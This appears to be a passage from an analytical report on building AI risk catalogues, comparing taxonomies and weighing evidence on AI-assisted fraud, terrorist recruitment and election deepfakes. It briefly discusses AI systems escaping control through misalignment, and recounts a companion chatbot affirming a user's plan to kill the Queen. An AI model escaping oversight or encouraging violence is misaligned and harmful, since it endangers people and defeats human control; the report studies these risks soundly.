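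Neither figure measures how often journalists wrote about loss of control. The domain on AI system safety, which featured in about a fifth of American articles, also covers chatbots' errors and weak safeguards. Allaham and colleagues found that within this domain, left-leaning American outlets wrote about unreliable systems, while right-leaning ones wrote about catastrophe and losing control of civilisation. The category on malicious use was similarly mixed. In right-leaning outlets it included complaints that the government was misusing AI to "push a leftist agenda", which few compilers would group with scams.

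The researchers could also retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages. They drew some of their search terms from articles in the AI Incident Database, so the two sources are not fully independent. A compiler should not count a risk that appears in both as confirmed twice.

### A company's own list

Companies that develop advanced AI publish safety frameworks that name the risks they intend to manage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these against 65 criteria. Nine of the companies tracked two to four areas of risk, and most did not explain why they left others out. None scored above 10% for having a process to identify new kinds of risk.

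The South Korean internet company NAVER scored 10% overall, against a median of 18%. Its framework (NAVER, 2024) introduces its list as the harms "that many people voice concern over" and divides them into loss of control and misuse. It defines loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and its main example of misuse is biochemical weapons.

Stelling and colleagues said NAVER should have cited the literature behind its choices, to avoid missing risks that experts had highlighted. They gave NAVER 25% for its coverage of known risks and zero for explaining why it left out risks such as nuclear weapons and manipulation. NAVER doesn't name fraud, terrorist recruitment or election deepfakes either, although a broad reading of "misuse" could include them.

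The criticism is fair, with some qualification. Public concern is a legitimate reason to look into a risk, and it put loss of control on the list, but it can't show that the list is complete or that the risk is likely. Citing the literature would have made the choices easier to check, though a company could cite twenty other lists and still only be repeating a common view.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, left out autonomy and self-replication, which make up a large part of loss of control, because the studies were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". NAVER, by contrast, included loss of control because people were worried about it. Neither company had to estimate a probability to reach its decision. Meta's framework treats fraud as a possible catastrophe, listing "widespread economic damage" from large-scale scams among the outcomes Meta must prevent.

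NAVER has since replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded. The new version, published in July (NAVER, 2026), has a nine-box grid that combines three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with three aims (protecting life and physical safety, protecting economic value, and preventing unjust discrimination). Fraud fits easily under economic value. Election deepfakes have no clear place, because a false video can mislead voters without injuring anyone, costing them money or discriminating against them. The new version no longer names loss of control, although it still describes its subject as "the AI risks that concern society". It builds on the old misuse category and mentions that AI agents may create risks that the company will have to define.

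### Where the four risks fall

The table places the four risks according to the published definitions of the MIT subdomains and the three classes that Bengio and colleagues use.

| Risk | MIT subdomains | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted fraud | Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Malicious use |
| Terrorist recruitment | None of its own; parts fit under toxic content, influence at scale, and targeted manipulation | Malicious use, with no chapter of its own |
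| Election deepfakes | Mainly disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; loss of human agency and autonomy | Malfunctions |

The MIT scheme puts fraud in the same category as plagiarism, blackmail and humiliating sexual imagery, so a score for that category is not a score for fraud alone. The category is numbered 4.3 in the paper by Slattery and colleagues but 4.2 on the project's website, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, where 4.3 is cyberattacks and weapons. Combining data from the two sources by number would therefore mix up the two categories.

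The category for terrorist recruitment depends on the method. Mass propaganda fits under influence at scale. A chatbot that shows extremist material to someone who wasn't looking for it fits under toxic content. Using a chatbot to influence sympathisers one at a time is "targeted manipulation of beliefs or behavior", which puts it in the same category as fraud.

An election deepfake fits best under disinformation, which MIT places in its domain on malicious actors. But it could also add to the "pollution of information ecosystem", which is in the misinformation domain. A video that one person makes to deceive voters can also contribute to a cumulative effect on what they believe.

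Loss of control is divided between two domains, AI system safety and human-computer interaction. The first has a subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals, which covers misalignment, and another on dangerous capabilities, which covers what a system could do, whether the cause is misalignment, a fault or a malicious user. The dangerous capabilities subdomain therefore includes a good deal of misuse. The domain on human-computer interaction includes loss of human agency, which ranges from people gradually handing over important decisions to people becoming mentally lazy. Bengio and colleagues make a similar separation, treating the erosion of human autonomy as a systemic risk.

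The causal classification separates the risks more cleanly, at least for misuse. In fraud, terrorist recruitment and election deepfakes, a human intentionally causes the harm after deployment. Loss of control is harder to place. MIT counts an outcome as intentional if it is the expected result of pursuing a goal, so an AI system's escape could qualify even though no human intended it. Loss of control can also happen before deployment, as with the Hugging Face break-in during internal tests, but only 13% of the risks in the repository concern that period.

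### How splitting and overlap change a ranking

Suppose that 100 experts each name the most serious AI risk, and that 40 choose loss of control, 30 choose fraud and the rest choose other things. If loss of control is one category, it comes first. If the questionnaire splits it into three, the 40 votes might divide into 16, 14 and 10, and fraud would come first with 30, even though no expert has changed their mind. If the compiler instead added up scores for each category, the split could favor loss of control, which would get three scores while fraud got one. This matters in practice because researchers have already used the MIT categories in an expert survey.

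It also matters whether a split separates alternatives or conditions. A sudden escape and a gradual handover of decisions are alternative ways to lose control. If they can't both happen and their probabilities are 2% and 3%, the total is 5%, so looking at only one underestimates the risk.

Capabilities and misalignment are different, because an AI system's escape would need both, plus the opportunity. The probability is then a product:

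P(loss of control) = P(capable) × P(inclined, if capable) × P(opportunity, if both)

With made-up values of 60%, 20% and 25%, the probability of losing control is 3%. An expert asked only about dangerous capabilities could correctly answer 60%, and a reader who mistook that for the probability of losing control would overestimate it by a factor of 20. The MIT scheme contains both kinds of split, and readers can't tell from the category names which is which.

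Overlap causes a different problem, which is double counting. Imagine a database with 100 cases of fraud and 80 cases involving deepfakes, of which 50 are both. Adding the categories gives 180, but there are only 130 cases:

cases in total = fraud + deepfakes − cases that are both

Slattery and colleagues avoid this double counting by putting each risk in the single most relevant category, though they acknowledge that many risks span several. The ranking then depends on which category the reviewer chooses. Putting the 50 shared cases under fraud gives totals of 100 for fraud and 30 for deepfakes, while putting them under deepfakes gives 50 for fraud and 80 for deepfakes.

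When a study allows several labels per item, its percentages can add up to more than 100%. In the news study by Allaham and colleagues, an article could count towards more than one domain, and the five most common domains alone add up to 128% in American coverage. The 31% for malicious use is therefore the proportion of articles that mention it, not its share of all the risks reported. It can't be compared directly with a percentage from the MIT database, which puts each risk in only one category.

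A compiler can avoid most of these problems by ranking scenarios instead of categories. A scenario describes who does what and what harm follows, such as "a violent group uses a chatbot to win over new members". It can have three MIT labels and still be one line in the ranking, and each recorded case counts once however many labels it has. A loss-of-control scenario also has to specify whether an agent deletes someone's files or people permanently lose the ability to stop AI systems, because both could go under the same heading.

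## Weighing the evidence on AI-assisted fraud

Fraud has by far the best statistics of the four risks. The FBI, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and British banks all publish yearly totals, but these are meant to measure how much money was stolen rather than which tools thieves used. Of the three, only the FBI has a category for AI.

### How AI enters a fraud

A fraudster has to find targets, write to them, often pose as someone they trust, keep the conversation going and get the money out. AI could help at every step, but the evidence that criminals use it is much better for some steps than for others.

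The evidence on using AI to find targets comes mainly from experiments. The use of AI to write fraudulent messages is better documented. The FBI describes criminals using chatbots to produce official-sounding emails that appear to come from a company's chief executive and give directions to wire funds. The British security minister, Tugendhat, described in *Fraud and AI* in October 2023 a chatbot called FraudGPT, on sale on the dark web, which supposedly drafted realistic bank emails and suggested where to put the malicious links. An advert for such a tool shows that someone hoped to sell it, which is weaker evidence of fraud than a victim's complaint.

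Criminals also fake faces and voices. IC3's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2025), a notice from the FBI's complaint centre, lists invented photos that convince victims they are talking to a real person, and the cloned voices used in distress scams. The notice describes these methods but doesn't give figures for how often criminals use them. The FBI has also seen job applicants use fake voices in online interviews, where a cough on the audio doesn't match the face on the screen. These applicants usually want access to the employer's computer network.

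The FBI links chatbot scripts to romance scams and puts 2025 losses in cases with a "likely" AI connection at $19 million.

AI seems to matter least in moving the money. Cases that also mentioned cryptocurrency, which criminals used long before chatbots, accounted for 74% of the losses in AI-related complaints. Two companies, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, say that criminals now use deepfakes to pass identity checks when opening bank accounts. That is plausible, since criminals need somewhere to put stolen money, but the companies give no count and have an interest in the claim because they sell anti-fraud technology.

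### The official totals

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from online crime to the FBI in 2025, up 26% from 2024, including $17.7 billion from fraud. The FTC received 3 million fraud reports that year, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from just over $12 billion in 2024, according to its *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Investment scams accounted for about half of those losses. Scams in which criminals pose as a business, official or other trusted contact cost $3.5 billion and made up nearly a third of reports (FTC, separate announcement, 2026). The FBI and FTC totals can't be added together because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI.

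In Britain, criminals stole £1.28 billion in 4.06 million cases, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which collects figures from banks and card companies. The report counts each card or account that lost money as a case, so it can count one person twice, and it leaves out failed attempts.

All of these totals are rough. Bagdoyan (2026) told Congress in *Consumer Protection*, on behalf of its audit office, that US agencies have no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of how many occur. The FBI's complaint form has no field for marking a complaint as scam-related. When the auditors asked for a figure, the FBI had to compile one, which came to about 589,000 complaints and $10.55 billion in 2023.

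Most victims also never report the fraud. Bagdoyan cites a 2015 Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement, and a study in which about 5% complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. If victims who don't report lose as much on average as those who do, total losses are about 7 times reported losses by the first figure and 20 times by the second. The FBI's $893 million in reported AI-related losses would then imply a total of about $6 billion or $18 billion. People who lose large sums are probably more likely to report, in which case both totals are too high.

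### What the "AI related" label measures

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Its analysts review complaints as appropriate and can add such labels, but the definition doesn't require proof that the criminal used AI.

The label can therefore include too much. If a salesman in an ordinary call centre persuades someone to put $50,000 into an "AI trading bot" that doesn't exist, the complaint would mention AI even though the fraud didn't use any. Schemes like this are common enough that the FTC has taken action against companies for false claims about how much money their AI could make. The FBI doesn't say how many of its AI-related investment complaints are about fake AI products. The label also covers crimes other than fraud, including 763 complaints of harassment or stalking.

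It can also miss many cases, because victims won't mention AI unless they suspect it was used. The table compares AI-related complaints with all complaints of the same type in 2025, using the FBI's counts.

| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
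| Romance and confidence | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Tech support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

Phishing, or sending messages that pretend to come from a legitimate company, has the lowest share of complaints that mention AI, yet writing a convincing message is one of the easiest things to do with a chatbot. This is most likely because people can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote an email, whereas a video of a celebrity recommending an investment may look suspicious afterwards. The shares probably depend as much on what victims notice as on what criminals do.

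The FBI's breakdown is also incomplete. It adds up to 13,496 AI-related complaints and about $799 million, so nearly 8,900 of the 22,364 complaints don't appear under any type of crime. Some of the shares in the table may be too low for that reason alone.

### The Arup case

A single well-documented case can show which steps AI performed. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. It asked for a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing until a video call with what looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only on checking with head office.

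Hong Kong police made the case public in February without naming the company, and said that everyone else on the call was fake. Police believed the fraudsters had made the footage in advance from publicly available video and audio. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images. It said its internal systems had not been compromised.

AI's documented role was in the impersonation. Fraudsters have sent messages like the first one for years, and the money left through ordinary bank transfers. But the deepfake probably affected the outcome, because the employee had doubted the message and believed the call. That is stronger evidence that AI made a difference than most complaints provide, though it doesn't prove that the fraud would have failed without AI, since a persuasive phone call might also have worked.

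The Arup case also shows how easily one theft can distort the statistics. The 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise that the FBI received in 2025 involved losses totaling $30 million, so one more loss as large as Arup's would have nearly doubled that figure.

### Experiments on phishing and scam calls

In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. The first group received generic phishing emails, and 12% clicked the link. Human experts wrote personal emails to the second group, and 54% clicked. An AI tool wrote to the third group after searching the web for information about each person, and 54% clicked. The fourth group received AI emails that a person had checked and adjusted, and 56% clicked. The AI's research on its targets was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

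With about 25 people in each group, the gap of 42 percentage points between the AI emails and the generic ones has a margin of error of about 23 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tie between the AI emails and the experts' emails is much less certain, because the margin of error is about 28 points either way and one could be considerably better than the other.

How much AI helps a criminal depends on how they write their emails now. One who already employs skilled writers would gain nothing per email, while one who sends the same message to everybody could get more than four times as many clicks. The second kind is surely more common, because skilled writing takes time, so AI's main contribution would be to let criminals tailor emails to each recipient quickly. However, the study measured clicks rather than money lost, and the volunteers knew they had signed up for a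 study, which may have made them less wary.

AI has improved at this task. In a study of 112 people published a year earlier, Heiding and other colleagues found that emails written by GPT-4 got 30% to 44% of recipients to click, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using rules about persuasion.

Richard Fang, Dylan Bowman and Daniel Kang tested the later steps in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024). Their agents held a phone conversation, obtained login details and used real websites to complete the theft. They succeeded in 20% to 60% of attempts, depending on the scam, and bank transfers were among the hardest. Because one of the researchers always played a gullible victim, the experiment shows that an agent could carry out the steps, but not how many real people would fall for the scams. It also did not compare the agents with human scammers. Both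 teams used models from 2024, and agents have become far more capable since.

### How much of the Binance theft was due to AI?

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that Binance, after its own investigation, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps.

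If the FBI applied its label to a complaint about this theft, the whole $6.3 billion would count as AI-related, seven times the figure for all of 2025. Segal's account suggests that this would be misleading. Counting the steps that used AI isn't a good measure either, because one step out of ten can make a theft possible.

A better method is to ask how likely the thieves were to succeed some other way. If that probability is q, then:

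expected loss due to AI = total loss × (1 − q)

AI accounts for $3.15 billion if q is 50% and $630 million if q is 90%. Nobody outside the investigation can estimate q with any confidence, but it is unlikely to be close to zero. The FBI also held North Korea responsible for a $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, which investigators traced to tampered wallet software, not an AI tool.

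The Binance case is also borderline fraud. The fake interviews were deception, but the hackers took the money by breaking in, so many catalogues would list the theft under cyberattacks.

### Has AI increased fraud?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) concluded that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. The figures for 2025 support both conclusions.

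Losses reported to the FBI tripled from $6.9 billion in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, to $20.9 billion in 2025. Over the same period, losses reported by British banks fell slightly, from £1.31 billion to £1.28 billion. If AI were the main force behind fraud, losses should have risen in both countries, since criminals could use it in both. The two sets of figures differ in coverage, and more than half of the FBI's total involves cryptocurrency. Even so, the contrast suggests that banks' defences and payment methods have a large influence on losses, whatever AI contributes.

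Losses by type of scam are ambiguous evidence of AI's role in fraud. A cloned voice or face would be most obviously useful for posing as a boss, a bank or the police. Yet British losses to "CEO fraud", the category closest to the Arup case, fell to £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021, and losses to people posing as banks or police were the lowest since 2020. Losses to investment scams, the category where the FBI finds most of its AI-related losses, rose 40% to £221.5 million. This might mean criminals gain more from chatbots and fake adverts than from imitating people. But UK Finance has an explanation that doesn't involve AI. Banks can warn a customer when the name on an account doesn't match, which helps against impostors but does little when the victim means to pay the criminal. Victims also take a long time to recognise investment scams, so some losses recorded in 2025 came from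 scams that began earlier.

Cheap human labour also limits what AI can add. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. A gang that pays its workers nothing saves less by using a chatbot than a legitimate business would.

The evidence is mixed on the British government's 2023 forecast that AI was highly likely to make fraud more frequent and sophisticated by 2025. Five days after the government published it, Tugendhat said that "relatively few AI-powered scams" had come to light. By 2025 the FBI was receiving dozens of AI-related complaints a day, so the prediction that criminals would adopt AI looks right. British fraud cases also rose 37% between 2023 and 2025, but most of the increase came from criminals using stolen card details for remote purchases,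 and the figures don't show whether AI played a role. The forecast also mentioned impersonation, and those cases fell 11% in Britain in 2025, according to UK Finance (2026).

Company figures can't fill the gap. The consultancy Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could raise American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. But the FBI's total for all online crime in 2023 was $12.5 billion, so Deloitte's starting figure seems to cover all fraud, whether or not it involved AI. BioCatch reported a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, while confirmed cases of people being tricked into paying rose only 7% across the industry. Both could be true if banks stopped most of the extra attempts. Someone compiling a risk list can use such figures to decide what to investigate, but shouldn't put them in a table beside police data.

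### What would make fraud catastrophic

Fraud already costs enough each year to count as a catastrophe when measured by total harm. To pass a single-incident threshold such as California's $1 billion, it would have to change in one of two ways.

Thieves can take more than $1 billion from a single institution at once, as the thefts from Binance and Bybit show. But people planned the Binance operation for months, so that theft probably wouldn't meet California's condition on human oversight, whatever its size.

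The other is a campaign in which AI agents carry out every step against a huge number of people at the same time. The total loss would be roughly:

loss = people contacted × share who are deceived × average payment × share of payments that go through

AI can raise the first two terms, as the phishing experiment suggests. The last depends mostly on banks, which in Britain stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. Banks have more trouble when customers make the payments themselves. Even then they often have time to intervene, because the average British romance scam involves nearly ten payments. The danger would be much greater if AI agents could also open accounts and move money faster than banks could freeze it. The closest thing to a warning sign is vendors' reports of deepfakes used in attempts to open accounts, but these reports are some of the weakest evidence on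 AI-assisted fraud.

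## Weighing the evidence on terrorist recruitment

Police in the European Union arrested 486 people for terrorism offences in 2025, five of them for recruitment, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). The FBI receives about five AI-related complaints every two hours. Arrests and complaints measure different things, but there are clearly far fewer recruitment cases to count than fraud cases.

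Five is probably too low a count of recruiters. Europol's breakdown puts each arrest under a single offence, and 11 arrests had no offence specified. In November, for example, Spanish police arrested a 31-year-old woman suspected of editing jihadist propaganda into her own productions and trying to recruit people on social media. A case like hers could easily be counted under propaganda, which accounted for 97 arrests. The breakdown also doesn't show whether a suspect used AI, so it can't give a base rate for AI-assisted recruitment.

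### Four activities under one heading

Writers on terrorism and AI often group four activities together: making and translating propaganda, approaching and grooming possible recruits, a chatbot reinforcing a lone person's wish to kill, and getting help to plan an attack. Only propaganda and grooming are strictly recruitment, because somebody is trying to win another person over to a violent cause. A lone person talking to a chatbot may have no recruiter, and someone who asks for help with an attack has usually already made up their mind.

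This matters most when a list includes a death toll. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists' use of the internet, has documented more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", linked to more than 70 deaths. The count includes other mass violence as well as terrorism, and it concerns help with attacks, so it is not evidence that AI recruited anyone.

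Recruitment has also become harder to define. Jonathan Hall, a barrister with privileged access to official information, was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026), he observed that terrorist groups in Great Britain now mostly inspire attacks rather than take part in them. One example is Terrorgram, an online far-right network that Britain banned in 2024. The man who attacked a gay bar in Bratislava in 2022 credited its publications in his manifesto. Terrorgram probably recruited him if recruitment includes winning people over with propaganda, but it may not have if the term covers only signing up members.

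### Propaganda

Extremists' use of AI for propaganda is well documented. Europol reports that in 2025 extremists used image, audio and video generators to make deepfakes, memes and other material. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) reports that Islamic State's Khorasan branch used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024. Others, mostly supporters rather than official accounts, have used AI to translate or repackage material from Islamic State's weekly newspaper.

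The available counts suggest that AI produced only a small part of extremist content, at least until early 2025. In 2023 Tech Against Terrorism archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated extremist content, a small fraction of what it identifies each year, according to DailyAI's *New report reveals how generative AI is being harnessed by terrorists*. Wells cites an analysis of posts on X by British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025, which found AI-generated content in about 2% of them. That sample wasn't limited to terrorists, and AI tools have improved a good deal since.

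Europol's previous annual report seems to suggest the opposite. A summary on Ground News' *Towards Jihadist Pogroms in Europe?* quotes it as finding that the use of generative AI for propaganda and hate speech had reached "unprecedented levels", especially on the far right. Both findings could be true, because these tools are new and even low use can be unprecedented. An increase from, say, 0.5% of posts to 2% would be a record but would still leave AI content rare.

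More propaganda doesn't necessarily mean more recruits. According to Europol, much of the AI-generated material is hate speech or "awful but lawful" content rather than explicit terrorist content. Wells found little evidence that extremist material online had surged or that AI-made propaganda resonated more with its audience. Islamic State Khorasan's AI newsreader never became an established format.

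Wells also compares extremists with organised criminals, who have adopted AI faster. Ideology may explain the difference better than a shortage of money or skill, since many of the tools are free and easy to use. A movement that relies on the authority of its leaders could lose followers if they learned that a chatbot wrote its messages, whereas a fraudster loses little if the victim later finds out. Extremists may also be satisfied with the methods they already have.

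Most of this evidence is about Europe, where terrorists kill relatively few people. Completed attacks in the EU killed five people in 2024, while terrorists killed just over 7,500 worldwide, according to figures Hall cites. The worst affected countries were Burkina Faso, Pakistan, Niger, Mali and Syria. In some countries with a severe terrorist threat, few people could see AI propaganda online. In Chad, only 13% of people used the internet in 2025, as Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) note in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*. A compiler who used the worldwide death toll to rate AI-assisted recruitment would therefore count many deaths that AI was unlikely to have influenced.

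### Approaching recruits

There is much less evidence on grooming. Europol states that extremists used bots with a limited set of prepared answers and chatbots based on language models "to boost recruitment", but it doesn't give a count. According to BISI's *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools*, the United Nations has warned that groups such as Islamic State could use AI tools for "micro-profiling and micro-targeting", but the warning isn't evidence that they have done so.

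Glazzard and colleagues, security researchers at Coventry University, concluded that studies had not yet provided evidence of terrorists using AI to micro-target recruits. Hall reached a similar view in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025). He knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation, but he had found some, presented as fun or satire, that would promote terrorism when given the right prompt.

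Europol might know of cases that these writers don't, because police forces send it information that researchers never see. But without a published case, outsiders can't tell whether a chatbot spent weeks grooming someone or only posted links to a channel.

Others are far more alarmed. Minniti (2025), in *Automated Recruitment*, writes that the role of AI in terrorist recruitment has "grown exponentially". The Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors jihadist groups, announced a "new era of terrorism" in a 117-page report covered by Swindle (2025), in *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals*. Broekaert and Clarke point to a precedent for this concern, which is that extremists built whole recruitment pipelines on social media before the platforms had moderation teams. But they also caution against assuming that each new technology will bring mass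 radicalisation. There is no official yearly count of AI-assisted recruits against which to check Minniti's claim of exponential growth.

Much of the disagreement is about what limits recruitment now. A patient, always-available chatbot could help recruiters a great deal if they have more interested people than they have time to talk to. But if few people are willing to join, a thousand extra conversations might produce hardly any recruits. Glazzard and colleagues lean towards this second view. They describe radicalisation as a messy social process that nobody has yet shown how to automate, and argue that people mostly ignore or resist messages that conflict with their existing beliefs.

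### The Chail case

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed his plan with a chatbot. The dates below are from *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023).

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail plans to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre |
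| February to April | He applies for military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and names his companion Sarai |
| 5 December | He tells the chatbot that he is an assassin |
| 11 December | The chatbot replies that his purpose is to live |
| 17 December | He tells it that his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
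| 22 December | He asks whether he could act earlier than planned, and it reassures him |
| 25 December | He surrenders to a police officer |

The chatbot can't have given Chail the idea, because he had formed the plan months earlier and had owned the crossbow for 23 days when he joined the app. But it did encourage him. When he wrote about assassinating the Queen, it replied in part, "That's very wise", according to Hall. The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with the chatbot, which is more than 200 a day. A psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution thought its supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Another, who was treating Chail, thought loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement.

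The chatbot may also have helped to stop Chail. He told police that while hiding in the grounds he remembered its message that his purpose was to live, and decided to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. Even with the messages in evidence and six days of psychiatric testimony, it is hard to say whether the chatbot made a killing more or less likely overall.

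No organisation recruited Chail. The sentencing remarks mention no group, recruiter or accomplice, and Replika was a commercial companion app that offered romantic role play. Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill, and wrote in his journal that he was not a terrorist. Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by the day of the offence but had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill, and imposed a nine-year sentence, to begin in hospital. The case belongs in a catalogue as an example of what a chatbot can do to a vulnerable user, and citing it as terrorist recruitment would be misleading.

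In his 2025 report, Hall wrote that this was the only case he knew of, anywhere, in which a chatbot appeared to have conversed about attack planning. Tech Against Terrorism's more recent count suggests that this is no longer true. Chail's conversations also took place 11 months before ChatGPT came out, so they are a poor guide to how current chatbots would respond. A benchmark now in development would test this with simulated users who are vulnerable to radicalisation, as described by dpsorg, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*

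### Experiments on extremist text

Very few experiments have tested how people respond to AI-written extremist text. Glazzard and colleagues cite a systematic review of research on AI and terrorism in which only 28 studies of any kind met the criteria.

The most relevant experiment, *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, tested whether AI-written text could pass as real. The researchers generated fake paragraphs from Islamic State magazines and fake posts from forums for "incels", an online subculture of men who resent women over their own lack of sexual relationships. Specialists in extremism gave the texts high scores for credibility, even though extremists use specialised language that should be hard for a model to imitate.

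This suggests that language is no longer much of a barrier to producing convincing fakes. It doesn't show that the fakes would recruit anyone, because a reader can believe that Islamic State wrote a paragraph and still find it repellent. The closest thing to a test of persuasion is the experiment on covert political propaganda summarised in Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024). The experiment measured agreement with a political message, which is very different from joining a violent group.

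Testing actual recruitment would require an enormous experiment. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1 in 100,000 people who read ordinary propaganda go on to join a group, and that an AI-written version doubles this to 2 in 100,000. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 comes from the usual standards for such studies, which are an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. The calculation gives about 2.4 million people per group. No ethics committee would let researchers show recruitment material to millions of people to measure how many became terrorists.

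### Why the marginal effect is hard to measure

Without experiments, researchers have to look for AI's effect in the records of real cases, where the numbers are small and unstable. EU countries reported 334 arrests for jihadist offences in 2023, 289 in 2024 and 347 in 2025, a fall of 13% followed by a rise of 20%. If AI had increased recruitment by 10%, the effect could not be distinguished from swings of that size. Arrests also depend on police work, and Europol warns that the recent rise in the total may partly reflect more effective enforcement.

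Individual cases don't solve the problem because many causes act together. The court heard about Chail's loneliness, depression, rejection by the army, childhood abuse, anger about colonial history and obsession with *Star Wars*, as well as the chatbot. Nobody can test what he would have done without one of these. Ordinary media can feature in a case in a similar way. Hall gives the example of Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper near a London mosque in 2017 and was obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs. Very few of its viewers can have become violent.

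Researchers also disagree about what radicalisation is. Glazzard and colleagues add that few studies follow people over time, so most rely on what people remember afterwards. They also say that deciding when radicalisation began or ended is a matter of interpretation. A study could therefore find that AI had shortened the process only because it used a later starting date.

Investigators see only part of the contact between recruits and recruiters. According to Europol, people often start with borderline material on large platforms and move to more private ones as the content becomes more extreme. A conversation with a chatbot can be even harder to find, because no other person is involved who might go to the police. The people investigators notice are also a skewed sample, since most of those who have a disturbing conversation with a chatbot and then do nothing will never appear in a case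 file.

Evidence that a suspect used AI isn't enough to show that it had an effect. If 70% of young people used chatbots, we would expect about 70% of young suspects to have used one even if chatbots had no influence on terrorism. A useful study would compare suspects with similar people who had never offended, and would look at what they discussed with the chatbot. Wells expects AI to appear in more terrorism investigations simply because more people are using it, so a rise in such cases could easily be mistaken for a growing effect.

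### The British forecast

The British government's 2023 forecast on terrorist recruitment was worded too loosely to be proved wrong, but terrorists had realised some of AI's "potential" by the end of 2025. They were certainly using it to make and translate propaganda. The main official evidence that they used it for direct recruitment is Europol's statement about bots and chatbots, which is not supported by figures.

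UK government officials also made two firmer predictions. They expected that by 2025 generative AI would be more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. So far that looks right for recruitment, because translated magazines and private conversations with sympathisers are old methods. They also predicted that obtaining physical supplies would remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks. This is consistent with the EU's experience in 2025, when lone attackers completed 12 attacks, nine of them with blades. But terrorists used knives long before chatbots existed, so this only weakly supports the forecast.

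Completed, failed and foiled attacks in the EU fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025. That counts against any claim that AI has already caused a wave of terrorism there. It is much weaker evidence about recruitment, since someone who joined a violent group in 2025 might not attempt an attack for years, or might only ever send money.

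## Weighing the evidence on election deepfakes

Election deepfakes are easier to find than terrorist recruiters because they can only sway voters who see them. Researchers have collected dozens of examples and tracked the funding for AI-made ads in the November 2026 US midterms. There is much less evidence about what voters did after seeing them.

### From a fake to a changed result

A deepfake has to pass through several steps to disrupt an election. Someone has to make it, many voters have to see or hear it, and some of them have to believe it. Some of the believers then have to vote differently or stay at home, and there have to be enough of them to matter. The number of votes it moves is:

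votes moved = voters × share who see it × share of those who believe it × share of believers who change their vote

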